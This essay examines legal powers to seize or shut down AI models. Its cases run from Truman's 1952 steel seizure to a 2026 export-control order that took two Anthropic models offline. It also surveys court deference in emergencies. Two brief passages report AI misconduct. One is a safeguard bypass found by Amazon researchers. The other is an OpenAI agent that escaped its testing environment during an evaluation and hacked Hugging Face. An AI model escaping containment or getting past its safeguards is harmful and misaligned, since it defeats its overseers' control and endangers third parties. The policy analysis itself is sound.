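### The steel seizure of 1952

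Seizure is the most drastic option, and President Truman used it in 1952 with no statute authorising it. The Supreme Court recounts the dispute in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers planned to strike at one minute past midnight on 9 April, during the Korean War. A few hours earlier, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The mills ran much as before, with the companies' presidents staying on as managers for the government. The order required Sawyer to return the mills once they were no longer needed for national defence.

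Truman had other options. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that he could have sought an order under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 sending the strikers back to work for 80 days. But Congress had passed that act over his veto, and the union had already postponed its strike for 99 days at the government's request. The Defense Production Act still gave the government power to requisition property, but its lawyers called this power "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". They argued instead that the president had an inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe.

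Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing. A district judge ordered the mills returned on 30 April. An appeals court suspended that order the same day, so the government kept the mills while the case went to the Supreme Court.

On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had rejected an amendment allowing such seizures in labour disputes. The president's command of the armed forces did not extend to private factories at home. Earlier presidents had seized businesses without permission, but in Black's view that did not give them Congress's power to make laws.

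Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues dissented. Vinson argued that Truman was preserving defence programmes Congress had voted for, and that Truman had promised to accept whatever Congress decided. After the ruling, Truman returned the mills and the workers went on strike for 53 days. Some munitions production slowed, but the catastrophe the government had predicted did not follow.

### Jackson's three categories and an AI company

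Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's. Jackson had himself defended the seizure of a strikebound aircraft plant in 1941, when he was Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. His opinion sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress wanted. As Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* summarises it, a president is strongest with Congress's authorisation, is in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and is weakest when acting against Congress's will. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the problem.

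Suppose an American developer is about to publish the weights of a frontier model that officials believe would let criminals shut down power grids. The president orders the commerce secretary to take possession of the company's data centres and all copies of the weights. This order could fall into any of the three categories.

| Jackson's category | What Congress has done | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
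| With authorisation | Passed a law allowing temporary seizure of an AI developer in imminent danger | Courts would probably uphold it, though the company could dispute the danger and claim compensation |
| Twilight | Never addressed the question | Uncertain. A seizure lasting days, reported to Congress at once, would have the best chance |
| Against Congress's will | Voted down a seizure clause and required a court order to block a model's release | Courts would probably strike it down |

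In December 2026, government lawyers could argue for the first category. The Defense Production Act still lets the president allocate "facilities", which they could call implied permission to take one over. The company would answer that Congress put requisitioning in a separate title and let it lapse in 1953. The company has the better argument, since the separate title would have been unnecessary if allocation already included seizure.

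The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order for "articles or materials". This power might help a government that wanted to use an AI model, if a court accepted that a model is an article, but it is poorly suited to stopping a company from publishing one.

Youngstown also gives companies less protection when the government merely stops buying from them. Anthropic relied on the case to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop its products. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on free speech and due process but rejected this claim, because the company had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's own constitutional powers.

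Leading AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so compensation for seizing one could be enormous, although for a short seizure the government would owe something closer to rent. If the seizure was illegal, the company might struggle to recover anything. In Youngstown, the Court noted doubts about whether owners could claim compensation for an unlawful taking, which was one of its reasons for deciding the case quickly instead of leaving the steel companies to seek damages later.

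Truman could also count on the mills to keep working under their usual managers. An AI developer depends on a few hundred researchers who could resign immediately, and seizing the company would not give the government control of any copies of the weights already outside it.

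## Ordering AI models offline: the United States in 2026

A government may be able to stop people using an AI model by pressuring its developer, without seizing anything, because many frontier models run on servers that their developers control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had taken its two most capable models offline worldwide. The department relied on export-control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad, and did not declare an emergency.

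### A voluntary review

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register 2026). It told security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

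Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Officials therefore could not base a licensing scheme on this order, but the Commerce Department could still try to require a licence under another law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Anthropic had taken part, letting the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attack its new models' safeguards in the weeks before release.

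### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Rasser describes the next day as a scramble. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in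 the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access even though the letter did not cover them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, also lost access, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

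The Commerce Department restored access in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5. He lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, the department removed the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops more of programmers' harmless requests.

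### The "is informed" letter

Export controls mostly work through published lists, which exporters consult to see whether a product needs a licence for a given country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, can act more quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve these letters, as Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July (S&P Global 2026).

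Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

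A more basic dispute is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model remotely. Sending a model's weights abroad would be the clearest case of an export. Giving them to a foreign engineer in California could count too, because the rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But an ordinary user sends questions to a server and gets answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

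The bureau's past positions weaken its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that access transfers the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

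*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument for the government. Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop tools for cyberattacks. That could justify controls on dangerous answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

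### Two accounts and one lawsuit

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's version. He said a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass and Anthropic had refused officials' request to repair the model or withdraw it. On this account, the letter was a reluctant last resort. Sacks compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon. Kessler later told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's testing centre for AI models.

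Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic then reviewed Amazon's report and found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could produce the same results. It also says that researchers from the testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how the centre's work supported a worldwide ban. The public cannot check, because the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month.

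Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers in Canada, who lost access to the models on which its product depends. It argued that no statute gave the department this power and that US law protects the exchange of information across borders. It also invoked the principle that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance, which was central to the Supreme Court's February ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs.

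Legion dropped the case once access returned, its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether the order was legal, so the department can send another such letter and make the same arguments.

### Evidence, proportion, reasons and appeal

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, a large technology company, so it was more than a rumour. But Amazon competes with Anthropic, and nobody has shown that an independent party checked the report before the letter went out. Officials also needed to know whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. By the rule set out earlier, an order is worth only the loss it would prevent. If attackers could get the same help from another public model, that loss was close to zero, even if the bypass was real. Anthropic had an interest in concluding that they could, but it named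 the models it had compared, so officials could have repeated the test within days.

The order was out of proportion to the problem described in the public record. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the case for a sweeping order. Once a foreign user has a dangerous capability, nobody can take it back, so it is safer to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That makes sense when the danger is grave and a pause does little harm. This pause removed a product that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people, and the company had no time to build a narrower restriction. It also barred some of the foreign researchers who might have helped with the repair. A deadline for fixing the problem, with a ban to follow if Anthropic missed it, would have been milder. Sacks says that officials did ask for a repair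 first, and if he is right, the order is easier to defend. But they put no such deadline in a formal order, and an export licence is an awkward tool for demanding a repair.

The department did worst at giving written reasons. In his letter, Lutnick cited laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later. Officials had good reason to keep the technique secret, but they could still have stated what kind of harm they feared and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. On 18 June, several members of Congress were still relying on press accounts and outside experts when they questioned the new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter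 to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Anthropic had poor options for appeal. It could apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement. Export regulations also let companies appeal many of the bureau's actions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that it exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. HSF Kramer concludes that a company in this position may do better by cooperating than by suing. This advice is sensible for a single company, but if every company follows it, the courts will never define the limits of the power.

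The government reversed itself quickly, which counts in its favour. Defenders of critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the department did not keep the controls as leverage after Anthropic installed the new filter.

### Rasser's 72-hour review

Rasser thinks the government lacked two separate things in June, an institution able to check such a claim and a legal power designed for acting on it. He proposes that Congress create both. When a credible report of an acute threat arrived, a new AI security agency would have 72 hours to review it. It could then issue a temporary order and have the finding independently validated, and it would owe a written determination within 30 days. The agency would also have to produce unclassified findings. The government would carry the burden of proof, an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could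 review the result. The remedy would depend on the finding:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow bypass of safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who want to misuse the model | Conditions on its use, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

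Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that three days would be enough for the agency because it would be checking one specific claim against test results it already held. Those results would come from the other half of his plan, a compulsory 30-day review before release. If nobody had submitted a model for review, the agency would have no earlier results to use.

Under these rules, a review that began when Anthropic received the letter would have ended on the evening of 15 June, and Fable 5 would have stayed available until then. If Anthropic's account is right, the remedy would have been a repair and monitoring. If Sacks is right, the agency could have restricted the model but would have had to explain the restriction in writing by mid-July. The main gain would have come from checking the claim before acting on it. Rasser's deadlines alone would not have brought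 the models back sooner, because the actual shutdown lasted 18 days, well within his 30-day limit.

Three days could also be too long. If a model were already attacking a power grid, officials could not wait for a review, and if AI were progressing at ten times its normal speed, 72 hours would bring as much change as a normal month. A statute could allow an immediate stop when harm is under way, with the 72-hour review to follow.

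### An escaped model and a kill switch bill

A month after the Anthropic order, a more serious incident showed how little the June tools covered. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced in July that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. The agent came from OpenAI and combined a GPT model with an unreleased one. It had broken out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation of hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

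An export licence would have done little to prevent the danger, since it did not come from foreign customers. Voluntary review might have missed it too, because the government gets access to a model for at most 30 days before release, and a model can do damage much earlier, while its developer is still testing it.

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down a model. A company without a working kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

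The higher fine far exceeds the $10,000 maximum under the Defense Production Act, but it may still not be enough. Defying an order for 30 days would cost at most $600 million, and in September OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would specify which companies, models and incidents the law covers. That agency is part of Homeland Security, so one department would both define the emergency and issue the order. The bill would still improve on the June letter, because Congress would have expressly granted the power.

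### Licensing without a licence

After June, developers had a strong reason to treat voluntary review as compulsory. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. It called this a short-term step. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. But when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" to limit a model's spread.

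The White House kept its finished review framework secret and would not say when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. Officials had given big companies a preview but largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

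The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The description fits because a developer that skips the review risks an export order at short notice, even though no statute requires a licence. Ordinary licensing would at least have published criteria and a formal decision that the developer could challenge.

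On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House to sign a one-page accord. The text, agreed to by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It refers only vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start". He had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models after a third-party assessment, with protections against political favouritism.

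Outside evaluators could be useful if the companies give them real access. But companies are most likely to break a moral promise when keeping it is expensive. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Trump also signed an executive order that day, which changes "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in official terminology, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The vice president used the occasion to stress that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

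### Three bills that would let the government block a model

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

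| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government may block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | An advanced model needs approval before release | Makes permission a condition of release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | The government may block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

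The FRONTIER Act interferes least with developers. But if the regulator can block a model without binding standards, the government and the developer may argue about what counts as dangerous, as they did in June. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer must wait for approval. That protects the public if officials are slow or short of staff, but it also lets them hold back a company they dislike by not answering. Requiring officials to decide by a deadline and to give written reasons for refusals would reduce that risk.

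Approval before release would not have settled either of the summer's cases. Amazon found the bypass after Fable 5 was released, and OpenAI's agent escaped before its newest component had been released. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI draft comes closest to covering the second case, because evaluators inside a company could watch a model while its developer was still testing it. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the tenfold speed assumed earlier, AI would make 15 years' worth of progress in that time. If a dangerous model appeared before the measures started, the government might have to fall back on another export-control letter.

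## What courts do with emergency measures

A company that received such a letter could go to court, where a judge would have to decide how much of the government's account to accept. Judges have usually accepted most of it in emergencies, though American judges have become more demanding since late 2020. Even when judges rule against a measure, they often do so after it has ended.

### Why judges hold back

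The government usually holds the evidence about a threat, and under the state secrets privilege it can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. A judge may dismiss a case that cannot proceed without that evidence. The Supreme Court set out the privilege in 1953, in a suit by the widows of three civilians who had died in the crash of an Air Force bomber. Without reading the accident report, the justices accepted the Air Force's claim that it contained secrets. The report, declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. Dickinson argues in *Protecting the U.S. National Security State from a Rogue President* that judges can be more sceptical of such claims and still protect real secrets.

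Judges also know less than officials do about armies, viruses or AI models. They fear wrongly blocking a measure because they may share the blame for a visible disaster, whereas the public may hardly notice the people harmed by a measure they wrongly uphold. Judges can also share the public mood. When a lawyer argued during the First World War that the military draft lacked popular support, Chief Justice Edward White called the statement "very unpatriotic".

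Courts depend on the executive to carry out their orders. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that Lincoln could not suspend habeas corpus on his own authority, but the army kept the prisoner anyway. A judge who expects to be disobeyed may avoid ruling against the executive.

When judges defer to the government in an emergency, they do so through ordinary legal rules and rarely say openly that it may do as it likes. They can demand only a weak justification for a measure, or leave it to the president to decide whether an emergency exists. They can also find that the person suing lacks standing, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury, or that the case is moot because the measure has ended. In 2013 five Supreme Court justices dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would intercept their communications,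 though the programme's secrecy made this almost impossible to prove.

### From smallpox to Guantánamo

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and was fined $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. Judges would step in only if a health measure had "no real or substantial relation" to the crisis or was beyond question a "plain, palpable invasion" of fundamental rights. *Safe at Home?* quotes this test in its discussion of stay-at-home orders. The standard is low, but the power at issue was also limited, since the state could fine Jacobson but could not vaccinate him by force.

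In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court deferred to the army on the exclusion of people of Japanese ancestry from part of California. The army had ordered them out in May 1942, as a step towards confining them in camps. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed and was convicted. The Court upheld his conviction by six to three in December 1944, a day after the government announced the end of the mass exclusion. The justices accepted the army's claim that it could not quickly tell loyal people from disloyal ones. In 1984 a federal judge threw out the conviction because the government had withheld from the justices intelligence reports in which other government experts contradicted the army.

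After the attacks of September 2001, the Supreme Court limited the government's power of military detention. Yaser Hamdi, an American captured in Afghanistan, spent more than two years in military detention without charge. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the justices ruled that he must have a fair chance to dispute the government's claims before a neutral decision-maker. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "a state of war is not a blank check for the President." The government released him to Saudi Arabia that October instead of proving its case.

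American forces took Lakhdar Boumediene from Bosnia to Guantánamo Bay in January 2002. Congress later tried to remove the courts' power to hear habeas corpus petitions from prisoners like him. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional by five votes to four. A trial judge then examined the evidence against Boumediene, found it insufficient and ordered his release. He left Guantánamo in May 2009, after more than seven years there.

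### What the case counts show

Famous cases are a poor guide to how judges usually behave, because lawyers remember them for being unusual. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) ran the first large statistical test in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*. They collected 3,344 Supreme Court decisions on civil rights and liberties from 1941 to 2001, 23 percent of them made during a war. They then matched wartime cases with peacetime cases that were similar in other ways, such as the Court's conservatism, the lower court's ruling and the importance of the case.

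People who claimed a violation of their rights were about ten percentage points less likely to win during a war, in cases unrelated to the war. That is a large drop, because such people had won about half their cases since 1953. The effect was consistent during the Second World War and small during Vietnam. In cases that arose from the war itself, such as those on the draft or war protests, there was no detectable difference between rulings during the war and after it.

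Judges could be equally deferential during a war and after it ends, so the second finding does not show that they resist the government in war cases. It also rests on only 62 cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers' own summary, *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, suggests that justices in war cases stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress authorised the president to act, in which case Congress shares the responsibility.

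Howell and Ahmed (2012), in *Voting For The President*, studied Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government was a party. In the cases that most directly involved the president, justices were 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government during major wars if the dispute was about the meaning of a statute, but war made no difference if it was about the Constitution. Reading a statute generously is a safer way to help a president, because Congress can amend the law afterwards, while a constitutional ruling is hard to undo.

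The effect may also fade quickly. According to Levey (2013), the Court became more conservative on civil liberties for only two terms after September 2001. None of these studies can fully correct for the justices' choice of cases, because the justices may put off the most awkward ones until a war is over.

### Courts in the pandemic

In *The Bound Executive*, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries in the first months of COVID-19 and found that courts and legislatures often constrained governments. Some judges insisted that governments follow the proper procedure for declaring an emergency. Others weighed restrictions against rights, or ordered governments to do more against the virus. In a shorter account of the study, Ginsburg and Versteeg add that courts supervised decisions to postpone elections.

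Ginsburg and Versteeg do not claim that every crisis works this way. A pandemic moves more slowly than an attack, information about it is scattered, and the national government needs local authorities to carry out its policies. An AI emergency might have none of these features. If the evidence sat in one laboratory and the danger grew within days, it would look more like a security crisis. They also count resistance by local governments as a check on the executive. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* objects that local governments are executives too and can threaten people's rights.

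In the United States, people filed more than 1,000 lawsuits against pandemic measures, and 112 succeeded on at least one claim by March 2023, according to Stanford's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic*. Governments' few losses involved some of the most important measures. Mok and Posner (2022) found in *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts* that governments lost 14.2 percent of non-religious civil liberties cases, and that the losses followed ideological lines. Republican appointees were more likely to side with gun and property owners, while Democratic appointees were more likely to side with people seeking abortions.

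The Supreme Court deferred at first, refusing by five to four in May 2020 to block California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that such decisions belong mainly to "politically accountable officials". By November more had been learned about the virus, but the result changed because Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, five justices blocked New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with outbreaks, which were stricter than the rules for many shops.

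The Supreme Court next ruled against federal agencies. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned many evictions to keep tenants from having to move into crowded homes or shelters. In June 2021 the Court left the ban in place by five to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the ban illegal but noted that it would expire in a few weeks. The Biden administration then issued a new, slightly narrower ban, which the Court ended on 26 August by six to three. The CDC had relied on a law that lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination and then allows "other measures" it judges necessary. The majority read that phrase to cover only measures like those listed.

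In November 2021 the workplace safety agency, OSHA, used an emergency procedure to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested weekly. The rule covered 84 million people. On 13 January 2022, three days after it began to take effect, the Supreme Court voted six to three to block it. The majority reasoned that OSHA's task was to protect people from dangers at work, and that COVID-19 was a danger everywhere.

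Michelle Mello, who co-wrote the study of the 112 successful lawsuits, objects that this way of reading statutes "really hamstrings agencies". Legislators add words like "other measures" because they cannot predict what an emergency will require. But if such words covered anything an agency considered useful, the list before them would be pointless. Mello and her colleagues do think it reasonable that judges now demand evidence and clear reasons, especially as an emergency wears on and officials learn more.

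*Covid-19, Human Rights, and Judicial Review in Transatlantic Perspective* (Fabbrini, 2023) compares 303 rulings by top courts in the European Union and the United States. In both places, judges at first deferred to governments on church closures and later became stricter. They differed on vaccine mandates, which European courts consistently upheld. Fabbrini attributes the difference to the politics of public health in America and to declining trust in experts there. These may be part of the reason, but the OSHA case was about the powers of one federal agency, and American states could still require vaccination.

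### Germany, Spain and Canada

Germany's "federal emergency brake" of April 2021 automatically imposed night curfews and limits on private gatherings wherever infections passed a set rate, and closed schools at a higher rate. The Federal Constitutional Court refused in early May to suspend the curfews, and in November it upheld all these measures. It gave parliament wide latitude because the science was uncertain, but it consulted outside experts and asked whether each measure had a legitimate aim and was suitable, necessary and proportionate. Weimar's judges had refused to review whether an emergency measure was necessary. The 2021 court also counted the law's short duration in its favour. The law had expired on 30 June.

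Spain's Constitutional Court ruled in July 2021, by six to five, that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency for its first lockdown. The constitution provides for a state of alarm, which the government can declare by itself for 15 days, and a state of exception, which needs parliament's prior approval. The majority held that confining people to their homes suspended freedom of movement rather than just limiting it, and only a state of exception allows that. The far-right party Vox, which had brought the case, won 13 months after the state of alarm ended, though people could then contest their lockdown fines. Awkwardly, the ruling protects parliament's role but steers future governments towards an emergency with more drastic powers.

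In February 2022 the Canadian government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act to end protests by truckers and others who had occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. Banks froze some protesters' accounts without a court order. The government revoked the declaration after nine days. In January 2024 a federal judge, Richard Mosley, held that the declaration was unreasonable because the law requires a threat to national security that existing laws cannot deal with. He also held that parts of the measures violated constitutional rights, but acknowledged that he might have agreed with ministers if he had been part of their discussions. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026, nearly four years after the emergency.

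### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

The eviction and vaccine cases helped establish the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. Vague or general wording is not enough. Judges are most suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law. In 2023 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to block Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt, even though the plan relied on an emergency statute.

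Trump's tariffs made the doctrine an issue under IEEPA. In February 2025 he declared emergencies over illegal drugs and imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over trade deficits and taxed imports from nearly every country. IEEPA, enacted in 1977, lets a president "regulate" imports, but no president before Trump had used it to impose tariffs.

On 20 February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do with foreign transactions, such as block or prohibit them, and none refers to raising revenue. The government could not name any other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Congressional Research Service's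 *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority agreed on these points but split over legal doctrine.

| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, with no exception for emergency statutes |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Should not apply to a foreign affairs statute, and the authorisation is clear anyway |

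The Court did not decide whether decades-old trade deficits were an emergency. The government had argued that judges could not review that question. Roberts observed that, on the government's reading, the President could impose unlimited tariffs just by declaring an emergency, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could take the power back.

Trump responded by imposing new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with "balance-of-payments deficits". His lawyers had told an appeals court that the section had no obvious application to trade deficits. A president who loses under one statute can often try another, though section 122 has limits on rate and duration that the first statute lacked.

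### What the ruling implies for AI

The tariff ruling would not stop a president from using IEEPA against a foreign AI developer. The statute lists blocking and prohibiting foreign transactions among the president's powers, so an order banning payments to such a company would be much easier to defend in court than a tariff, though the exclusion for information would still apply. An order charging American developers a fee for serving foreign customers would look more like a tax. IEEPA would be a weak basis for licensing all frontier models, including those that Americans build and use at home.

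The justices' votes also suggest that a domestic AI order would face more resistance than one aimed abroad. The three dissenters in the tariff case objected to applying the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, but all three had voted against the eviction ban, the workplace vaccine rule and the student debt plan. Six justices have been willing to limit broad claims of domestic emergency power. Kagan and Sotomayor dissented in all three of those domestic cases, and Jackson, who joined the Court in June 2022, dissented in the student debt case. But all three read IEEPA strictly in the tariff case without relying on the doctrine. This is only a forecast. The government would describe almost any AI order as a matter of national security, and the September ruling against Anthropic shows that judges may still defer on such matters.

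The size of the order would matter too. Roberts noted that the tariffs lacked precedent and that the government estimated their effect in the trillions of dollars. An order against one dangerous model might be just as new but have a far smaller effect. A permanent licensing system for the whole industry would be closer to the tariffs. Rasser concludes that if courts extend the doctrine to AI, a clear law from Congress will be the only durable basis for restrictions. Such a law would have to name the main powers, such as ordering a model offline or securing its weights, because a general phrase like "other necessary measures" might fail in court, as it did for the CDC.

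### Who can sue, and when a win arrives

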